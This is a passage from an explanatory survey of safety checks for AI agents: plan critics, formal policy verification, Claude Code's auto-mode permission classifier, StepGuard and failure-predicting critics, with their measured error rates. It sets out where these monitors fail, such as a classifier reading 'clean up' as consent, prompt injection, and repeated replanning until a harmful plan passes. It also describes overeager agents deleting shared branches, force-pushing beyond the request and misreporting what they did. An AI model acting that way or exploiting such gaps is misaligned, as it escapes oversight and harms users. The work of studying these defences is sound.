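To test Safiron, Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench, a set of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. They took scenarios and tools from an existing safety benchmark, had a language model write out the details of each tool, and asked human experts to verify them. Eight open models from five developers then generated the plans. The risky plans were altered versions of harmless ones, often changed by a different model from the one that wrote the original, which made them harder to recognise by a single model's style.

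Three reviewers (two doctoral students and an undergraduate in computer science) independently judged whether each pair of plans was plausible and the risk correctly labelled. They kept only the pairs that all three approved, then removed near-duplicates and balanced the four types of alteration. Requiring unanimous approval makes the labels reliable, but it also removes doubtful cases. The request to "clean up old branches" is dangerous because reasonable people could disagree about what it permits, so a plan for a request like that might never have reached the benchmark.

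The table compares Safiron with some of the paper's general models. The paper calls the share of risky plans caught "precision", but by its own formula this is recall. It does not list false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures. GPT-5 was right on 42.5% of the 1,672 plans, or about 711. About 664 of those were risky plans it caught, so it passed only about 46 of the 1,001 harmless ones.

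| Model | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged (calculated) | Right category, among risky plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 97.3% | 7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 95% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 92% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 54% | 31.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 49% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.2% | 31% | 24.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught almost all the harmful plans because they flagged nearly every plan they reviewed. Safiron, a much smaller model, caught nearly as many with far fewer false alarms, but it put more than a third of the plans it caught in the wrong category. Some of these errors may matter little because the categories overlap. For example, leaking customers' card numbers violates privacy and can also cause financial loss.

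The comparison probably exaggerates the general models' false alarms. Safiron is prompted to report "any security or safety risks" and to reply "There are no risks in these actions" if it finds none. For harmless plans, the researchers scored answers by searching for that sentence, which Safiron had learned to produce in training. If the general models received the same prompt, one that mentioned a minor risk, such as limited logging, would count as having flagged the plan. Yet a plan can contain a risk and handle it properly. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, separates whether a source of risk is present from whether the agent's behaviour is unsafe. The general models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

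Safiron had other advantages. Huang and colleagues kept the benchmark's plans out of its training, but the training plans had the same four alterations and eight categories. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the eight models that wrote the benchmark, also generated the training data. The filter that selected training plans was trained on the reviewers' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep. High scores therefore show that Safiron recognises this family of synthetic risks, but they are weaker evidence that it recognises harm that arises in other ways.

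A smaller test went somewhat further. For each of two multi-agent systems, two people edited harmless plans by hand to make them harmful, giving 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans per system. With the adapter, Safiron's accuracy was above 90%, though lower than on Pre-Exec Bench. But the harmless plans still came from AuraGen, and the editors were trying to create harm, whereas an overeager agent, like the one that deleted the remote branches, goes wrong while trying to help.

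False alarms would also matter more in real use, where risky plans are presumably rarer than the benchmark's 40%. If 1% of 10,000 real plans were risky, Safiron at the same error rates would catch 97 of the 100 risky plans but also flag about 660 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

### Turning a policy into a rule

The alternative is to write down what a plan must never do and have a program check the plan against it. The program checks whether plan π satisfies property φ, which Dantas and colleagues write as π ⊨ φ. The property is usually a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events.

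A policy for the branch example might be that the agent must ask the user before it deletes anything from the shared server. As a condition on the plan (a₁, …, aₙ), this becomes:

φ: for every i, if aᵢ = delete_remote, then aⱼ = ask_user for some j < i.

A program can test this with a small automaton that moves between three states, "not asked", "asked" and "violation", as it reads the plan.

1. It starts in "not asked". Listing the branches, picking the old ones and deleting them locally do not change the state.
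2. If it reaches a remote deletion while in "not asked", it moves to "violation" and the program rejects the plan.
3. If it reaches a step that asks the user, it moves to "asked", and later remote deletions are allowed.

The agent's original plan fails at the remote deletion, and inserting a question before that step makes it pass. The test takes almost no time and gives the same result on every run, but it checks only what the formula contains. A plan that asks the user about the report's format would also pass, unless the rule specifies what the question must ask. The rule also cannot ensure that the agent stops if the user says no.

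### Three systems that use formal methods

Dantas and colleagues classify three systems as pre-execution checks, and label Agentproof as static analysis, VeriGuard as theorem proving and VerifyLLM as enforcement. The systems examine different things, and only Agentproof proves anything about the order of the agent's steps.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks agents whose developers have laid out the possible steps in advance as a graph. A plan is one path through this graph, which may contain branches and loops. Agentproof pairs each step with each state of the automaton and searches every pair that the agent could reach from the start. Xavier and colleagues prove that if none of these pairs is a violation, no path through the graph can break the rule. The check takes well under a second even on graphs of 5,000 steps.

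Agentproof has a more direct test for rules like the one about remote branches. It removes every step that involves a person and checks whether the agent can still reach the sensitive tool. If the agent can, some path avoids human review, and Agentproof prints that path for the developer.

Because Agentproof checks every path through a workflow, it can find faults that test runs miss. In one of 18 test workflows, it found a path on which an email draft could skip human review, which ten random runs had never taken. It may also flag paths that the agent would never take. Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows themselves and deliberately put faults in them, so the results do not show how common such faults are in practice.

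One of Agentproof's example rules is weaker than its name suggests, so a correct proof that a workflow follows it can mislead. The "deploy approval" rule requires that an approval eventually follow each deployment of new software. As Agentproof defines such rules, a violation occurs only if a second deployment begins before the approval. A workflow that deploys once and never gets approval would therefore pass. So would one that asks for approval when the software is already live.

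Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a system from Google, start from a policy in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a short Python function that allows or refuses an action, along with conditions the function must meet. The system puts any ambiguities to the user, tests the function, and passes it to a program verifier that tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. For the branches, C_post could require the input "approved" to be true whenever the function allows a remote deletion. If the proof fails, the language model uses the verifier's error report to revise the function.

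The proof therefore covers the policy's code and not the agent's plan. The function later allows or blocks each action, using inputs that a language model fills in from the agent's text. If that model interprets "clean up old branches" as permission to delete remote ones, it sets "approved" to true and the verified function allows the deletion.

In tests with the agent model Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard cut the average success rate of attacks from 51.9% to zero, as did asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy. Agents finished 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the language model check. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof.

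*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses logic more loosely. It translates a household task into a formula such as F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve), where F means "at some point". A language model then reads the robot's plan a few actions at a time, guided by the terms of the formula, and looks for steps that are misplaced, missing or redundant. It does not look specifically for harm, and it proves nothing. A plan that serves the tea before heating the water would satisfy the example formula. The language model's review improved the plans far more than the translation into logic did. Removing the review lowered the corrected plans' similarity to reference plans from 0.183 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 means identical, while removing the translation lowered it only to 0.178.

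### Guarantees, and who writes the policy

| System | What it examines | What a pass means | Where the policy comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | One whole plan | A trained model found no risk | The researchers' eight categories and their examples |
| Agentproof | Every path through a fixed workflow | No path breaks the written rule | A developer writes it in a small rule language |
| VeriGuard | The policy's code, then each action | The code meets its conditions, if its inputs are right | A user states it, a model formalises it and the user checks it |
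| VerifyLLM | Short stretches of one plan | A language model found no misplaced, missing or redundant step | A language model derives it from the task |

A formal guarantee is useful only if the rule is correct. Writing rules takes expertise, and language models do it unreliably. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. 96.1% of the translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These were planning problems, not safety policies, so the rates may differ for rules like the one about branches. Whatever the rate, a program that checks a plan against a mistranslated rule can certify a harmful plan as safe.

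Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs depend on the user checking that the generated conditions match what they meant. But someone who states a policy in plain words may be unable to read the formal version. It would be easier for the user to test the rule on a few plans it should accept and a few it should reject, and doing so would have exposed the weakness in the deployment rule.

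Enforcing a rule also requires the right information. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a tool for cancelling airline tickets that takes only a ticket number. Enforcing a policy that customers may cancel only their own tickets required adding the customer's identity as a second input. Six of the 16 tools in the same benchmark needed such extra inputs, as did six of the eight in a medical benchmark.

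Safiron doesn't require developers to write a rule for each danger. It can flag a harmful plan that no developer anticipated, if the plan resembles something in its training data. But it isn't guaranteed to catch every violation, even of a prohibition that a company could state in one line. It makes sense to use rules for the few actions that must never happen without permission, and a trained model for harms that are hard to define.

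### What the plan leaves open

Neither Safiron nor a formal rule can judge details the agent hasn't filled in yet. For example, "Delete the selected branches" would be disastrous if the selection included the branch that customers' software is built from, but harmless if it contained only two abandoned experiments. Rejecting every plan with an unknown input would rule out most useful plans. A plan critic could instead approve the plan on condition that the agent returns for review once it knows the branch names.

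Approval also applies only to the plan that the critic reviewed. An agent may depart from it because a command failed or a web page contained hostile instructions. Xavier and colleagues warn that Agentproof's guarantee likewise lapses if the workflow changes during the run, unless the program checks the new version.

Instead of refusing a task when its plan is rejected, an agent can revise the plan and resubmit it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control robots, notes that replanning preserves more of the agent's usefulness than refusal does, but may still produce an unsafe plan after repeated attempts. If the reviewer sometimes misses harm, each new attempt is another chance for a bad plan to pass. For example, if a reviewer had an independent 3% chance of missing each harmful plan, a planner that submitted five harmful versions would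 get at least one through about 14% of the time. Limiting the number of revisions reduces this risk, as does handing the case to a person after the second rejection.

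## Checking each tool call before it runs

An agent with an approved plan can still make a harmful tool call, because the plan leaves details such as branch names open and the agent can change it after unexpected results. Many agents never write a plan.

An action gate checks each call once its arguments are complete. *StepGuard* writes the inputs available to such a gate at step i as (u, T, Hᵢ, aᵢ), where u is the user's request, T the tool descriptions, Hᵢ the earlier calls with their results, and aᵢ the proposed call. Gates differ in how much of this they receive. Claude Code's gate, auto mode, deliberately leaves out the results of earlier calls.

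### How auto mode handles a tool call

By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. A tool call passes through up to four checks:

1. Claude Code applies fixed rules. It blocks calls that the user or company has forbidden and runs those on an allowlist, which covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search. Users can add narrow rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any rule that would permit almost any program.
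2. File edits inside the project folder run without further checks, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model with written criteria. In a fast first stage it answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the call, the same model receives the same input again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict.

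When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and hands the case to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Anthropic's documentation sets out an order of priority for the classifier's criteria. A few rules, such as the one against sending private data outside the company, apply whatever the user says. Others do not apply if the action fits a listed exception or the user has described that exact action in a message. For example, one of these rules forbids force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The user can authorise a force-push by writing "force-push this branch", but not with a general request such as "clean up the repo".

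### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of the calls.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a wrong verdict, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes the results because prompt injections come from web pages and files. An injection can still mislead the agent, but it cannot reach the classifier directly. Before the agent reads the results, a separate program scans them for suspicious instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

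Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it received the explanations and results as well. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where an argument came from. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number returned by a real query from one the agent made up.

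Claude Code has since restored some of the missing context. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the program itself looks up the repository's state and passes it to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by adding such facts. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier before and after the change, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

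### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Good calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only flagged calls, so it can clear false alarms, but it can also clear correct flags and cannot catch anything the first stage missed. Of the roughly 850 good calls that the first stage flagged, the second stage cleared all but about 40. It also cleared about one in nine of the correctly flagged overeager actions, which lowered recall from 93.4% to 83%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because a gate that wrongly blocked one call in twelve would constantly interrupt long tasks.

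Nine misses in 52 cases leave the 17% uncertain. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the standard Wilson formula for a 95% confidence interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the share of overeager actions the gate might miss. That range assumes a random sample, but Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and they may be harder to catch.

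In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), the agent tried to force-push. The classifier identified the force-push as destructive but treated the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as covering a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

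### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The classifier should misread consent most often when requests are vague, and independent tests support this. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the agents' actions that went beyond the permitted targets. This was partly because the classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues note that this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests.

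*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested the automatic checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same tasks, which include cleaning up branches. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

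The checkers often lacked the information to do better. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. For instance, the benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions again.

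| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the earlier ones because the checkers judged the same actions a second time, with different results. Across three rounds with unchanged requests, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

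Both kinds of error fell, although reducing one usually increases the other. The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, and none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. For a vague request, asking the user one question at the start may therefore prevent more harm than improving the gate.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a checker should receive tool results, using the same procedure with nine models. When the limits of the user's permission weren't stated, misses stayed at about 60% even if the checker received the results and details such as who owned each file. When the limits were stated, the same information cut misses from 9% to 1%. Knowing that a branch belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker also knows that the user's permission excludes colleagues' branches. This partly supports Anthropic's decision to leave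 results out, but suggests that leaving them out does more harm when users are precise.

### When a block is not a judgment

When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, in Claude Code's checker, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but this apparent improvement came from refusals. Opus refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks a call if it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

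In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how easily such failures can be mistaken for safety. Their benchmark presents the same operation, such as a refund, with and without valid permission. When they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a verdict with a structured explanation, it let none of 80 forbidden operations through. Only 22 of those blocks were real denials. In the other 58 cases, the program could not read the format of the model's answer. The same fault blocked permitted operations, so only 10 of 80 went ahead. Forcing the model to use a fixed format raised this to 71, and still no forbidden operation got through.

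### The study with 1,053 paid testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which was never run, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it.

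The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

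Several features of the study limit what it can prove about ordinary users:

- The testers worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and knew less about what a command might destroy.
- They knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.
- Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and it was dangerous on its face. The study did not test cases like the branch deletion, where the command is ordinary and the doubt is about permission.
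- Anthropic designed the comparison and reported no false alarm rate for either side on the same prompts.

These limits are unlikely to reverse such a large gap for obviously dangerous commands, and Anthropic's analysis of real sessions found a difference in the same direction. The study does not show that auto mode does better than a careful engineer who knows the system, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation.

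### StepGuard, a gate that reads tool results

Unlike auto mode, StepGuard receives the results of earlier calls. It is a small open model (4 billion parameters) trained specifically to judge proposed actions.

StepGuard's training data come in matched groups. A language model writes a run with one unsafe step. The system keeps everything before that step and generates two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to carry on. Since these runs are identical up to the decision, StepGuard has to learn from the action itself. Each group also contains a harmless run with the same tools, so that it does not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

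After this first stage of training, StepGuard was too strict. It judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The developers then used a version of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that also trained Safiron, which keeps track of the gap

Δ = accuracy on safe examples − accuracy on unsafe examples

The next update gives more weight to answers about safe examples if Δ is below its target, and to answers about unsafe examples if Δ is above it. Accuracy rose to 78.4% on safe examples and fell to 86.4% on unsafe ones.

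The developers then attached StepGuard to a working agent. On the first two benchmarks below, attackers plant hostile instructions in what the agent reads. On AgentHarm, the requests themselves are harmful, and harmless versions of the tasks measure usefulness.

| Benchmark | Harm, without → with StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
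| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 (score) | 70.9% → 52.8% |

The paper's headline results are a 77.3% cut in successful attacks and a 2.8-point drop in usefulness, averaged over the first two benchmarks. On AgentHarm, usefulness fell by 18 points. StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per call, or 7% of the total time on AgentDojo.

These results show that a gate can read hostile text and still block most of the actions it prompts. They do not settle the disagreement with Anthropic, because the tests included no attackers who adapt to the gate. The benchmarks also focus on attacks and harmful requests, whereas auto mode's classifier is tuned to catch mistakes by an agent that is trying to help.

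### Showing the gate what a command does

When a command runs a script, the conversation and earlier results might not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated environment without network access. Caper then gives a language model a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the previous state.

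In 102 test tasks, the requested command had a hidden harmful effect, and each task had a harmless version with the same command. Without the report, the approving model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%. Approval took about three seconds either way.

Caper is of little use for checking a command that deletes a remote branch, because the effect takes place on another machine. Its report could show only that the command tried to contact the server. A gate has to judge such actions from the information it has about the server, which is difficult. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's desktop, found that the best gate judged 79.9% of single actions correctly, but accuracy dropped substantially when the danger depended on the state of the system.

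### Gates that look for mistakes and waste

A gate can also check whether a call is correct and necessary. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests three such checks on 580 office and customer service scenarios. Before each call, one check looks for missing or invalid arguments, another for a required tool that the agent has skipped, and a third for redundant or irrelevant calls. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.5 and receive the full conversation. If any check fails, the agent gets the combined feedback and can retry up to twice. If the call still fails, the system blocks it and alerts a person.

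With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of the 151 scenarios that had originally failed (19.9%) into successes, and 2 of the 429 that had originally succeeded (0.5%) into failures. This raised the overall success rate by 4.8 points. General safety instructions in the agent's prompt raised it by only 0.4 points.

The 0.5% is not comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, which is the share of good calls blocked. Naik and colleagues counted good runs that ended in failure. If a check wrongly rejected a call and the agent recovered, the run still counted as a success, so the checks may have raised many false alarms that the 0.5% leaves out. The detailed result covers one model in one software framework. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios and graded the runs, so the checks may have scored better because their criteria for a correct call matched the grader's.

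The two types of gate complement each other. In the branch example, the check for redundant calls should flag the fifth listing, which auto mode lets through.

### The gate and the remote deletion

Suppose Claude Code is in auto mode and the user has written only "clean up old branches". The agent first lists the branches, and the gate lets this run because it changes nothing. The agent then issues a command to delete twelve named branches from the shared server. This command goes to the classifier because no allow rule covers it and it is not a file edit.

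The first stage should flag the deletion. The second-stage classifier should then find that deleting shared branches matches a block rule, that no exception applies, and that the user's message does not describe this action. Anthropic lists this incident among those that auto mode would block. The agent receives the reason for the block and can ask the user, who might reply, "Delete those twelve from the server too." That message describes the exact action, so the gate now allows it.

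The block is likely but not certain, since the classifier's typical mistake is to treat "clean up" as consent. The gate may also stop harmless local deletions that the user wanted, because under Anthropic's criteria a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a batch of them, even locally.

Once the user has agreed, the gate offers little further protection. The classifier has the twelve names but not the listing with their dates, so it cannot detect that a colleague added work to one of them yesterday. A gate like StepGuard receives the listing, so it has the information needed to flag the deletion. Neither gate would catch the agent reporting nine deletions instead of twelve, because the final message to the user is not a tool call.

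## When an intervention makes the agent worse

When an action gate wrongly blocks a call, the agent usually needs only one retry, but sometimes it fails the whole task. The risk is greater with critics that look for failure instead of harm. Such a critic reads the run so far and, if failure seems likely, intervenes by undoing the last action, adding a warning or handing the task to a stronger model. Any of these can ruin a run that was about to succeed, so a critic can predict failure well and still lower the success rate.

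### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when such interventions help. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks twice, once alone and once with a critic that can intervene. Each task falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disrupted) | D |

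Three rates follow from this table:

- The failure rate, p = (A + C)/N, is the share of tasks on which the agent fails alone.
- The recovery rate, r = C/(A + C), is the share of those failures that turn into successes with the critic.
- The disruption rate, d = B/(B + D), is the share of the agent's own successes that turn into failures.

With the critic, the number of successes changes by C − B. Since C = N·p·r and B = N·(1 − p)·d, the success rate changes by

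Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms with p gives p(r + d) > d, so the critic helps only if

p > d/(r + d)

If the critic is as likely to rescue a failing run (probability r) as to spoil a successful one (probability d), the agent must fail more than half the time before the critic improves its success rate. An agent that rarely fails has few runs to rescue and many to spoil. The critic's accuracy matters only through its effect on r and d.

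### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend that developers measure p, r and d before deployment by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic. They advise turning the critic on only if p exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

They tried this on ALFWorld, a simulator in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed on 89% of the 50 pilot tasks. The recovery rate was about 0.12 and the disruption rate about 0.56, so the threshold was

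0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82

The failure rate was above this, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

Now suppose that a better agent fails on only 30% of tasks, while r and d stay the same:

0.30 × 0.12 − 0.70 × 0.56 = −0.356

The same critic would now lower the success rate from 70% to about 34%. In practice r and d would probably change too, since they depend on the agent and the tasks.

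In the pilot, undoing the agent's actions raised success by 4.7 points. The formula gives the same result, but this isn't evidence for it because it rearranges the counts from the same runs. Applying the pilot's rates to other tasks is a better test. On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 94.2% of the time, so the pilot's rates, r and d, predict a gain of about 8 points. The actual gain was between 1.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the type of intervention, so the critic helped, but much less than the pilot's rates predicted.

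One reason may be that the pilot had few successes to disrupt. At a success rate of 10.7%, the agent completes about five of 50 tasks, so one more or one fewer disruption changes d by 20 percentage points. The estimate of r is similarly poor when an agent almost always succeeds, because the pilot then has few failures.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

The critic in these experiments was a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labelled with whether the run succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. This is the probability that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random step from a failing run than to a random step from a successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, so the figure is less certain than it would be with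 1,372 independent steps.

The system intervened whenever the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, up to three times per run. The rollback version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. The other version kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tried both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence, for a total of four combinations.

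Three agents were tested on HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining facts from several documents), GAIA (30 varied tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Change with the critic, worst to best version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
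| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

Even the best version of the critic had effects ranging from a 30-point loss to a 2.8-point gain. It helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed.

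All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues traced began in the first two steps, in runs where the agent already had the right answer. Asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B had the right answer immediately, but the critic intervened and the agent started a search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of runs in which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

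More accurate failure prediction would have helped little. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent's success rate was 57% without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted at random equally often. Changing the critic's threshold never brought success above 54%. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, could gain 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. That works for answering questions, but an agent that sends emails or deletes branches cannot do everything twice and discard one version.

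A critic with 14 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was slightly worse at predicting failure, with an AUROC of 0.927 at best. The researchers did not let it intervene in any runs. The result suggests that the training data were too narrow for a larger model to help, but a much stronger critic might still disrupt fewer runs.

### How far these results extend

The GAIA experiment used only 30 tasks, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. The losses for Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7 are smaller than that and could be due to chance, but MiniMax-M2.1's loss is far too large to be explained by chance. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is also close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

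The paper attributes the losses to disruptions outnumbering recoveries, but this explanation is less well supported than its success rates. For GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA together, the appendix lists 58 recoveries and only 13 disruptions, which would be a clear net gain, but the main results show no gain on either benchmark.

The interventions were also deliberately crude. The warning did not explain what was wrong, so an agent with a correct answer could not tell that the warning was mistaken. More detailed feedback had mixed results. When the agent's own model wrote a specific explanation, the success rate with warnings on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

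All three agents date from before February 2026, and newer ones fail less often. In an October study, two newer open models completed 74.5% and 52.5% of ALFWorld tasks without help. Newer agents also seem better at correcting themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that use computers and websites. The agents fixed 725 unaided, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. A critic that reacts to every error will therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. Duan and colleagues did not test interventions, so they did not measure how much harm such interruptions do.

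### Learning when to intervene

A critic trained to predict failure estimates what will happen if the agent continues, but deciding whether to intervene also requires estimating whether intervention would change the result. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Calibration Is Not Control* by replaying ALFWorld runs to the same point and trying each option from there. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing the task to an expert was the best choice in 46%, and giving up was best in 48% because the expert would have failed too. The two kinds of state had similar scores, so no score threshold could separate them.

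They then trained a controller on the results of the interventions. On 300 new tasks, it handed 35% to GPT-5.4, and the overall success rate was 45%. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48%, and the overall success rate was 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%, so some of GPT-5.4's interventions made the outcome worse.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, applied the same idea to a simpler intervention, which gives the agent a fresh description of its surroundings in case it has outdated information. Their controller estimates the probability of success without the refresh, p₀, and with it, p₁. It then calculates

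u = (1 − p₀)·p₁ − λ·p₀·(1 − p₁)

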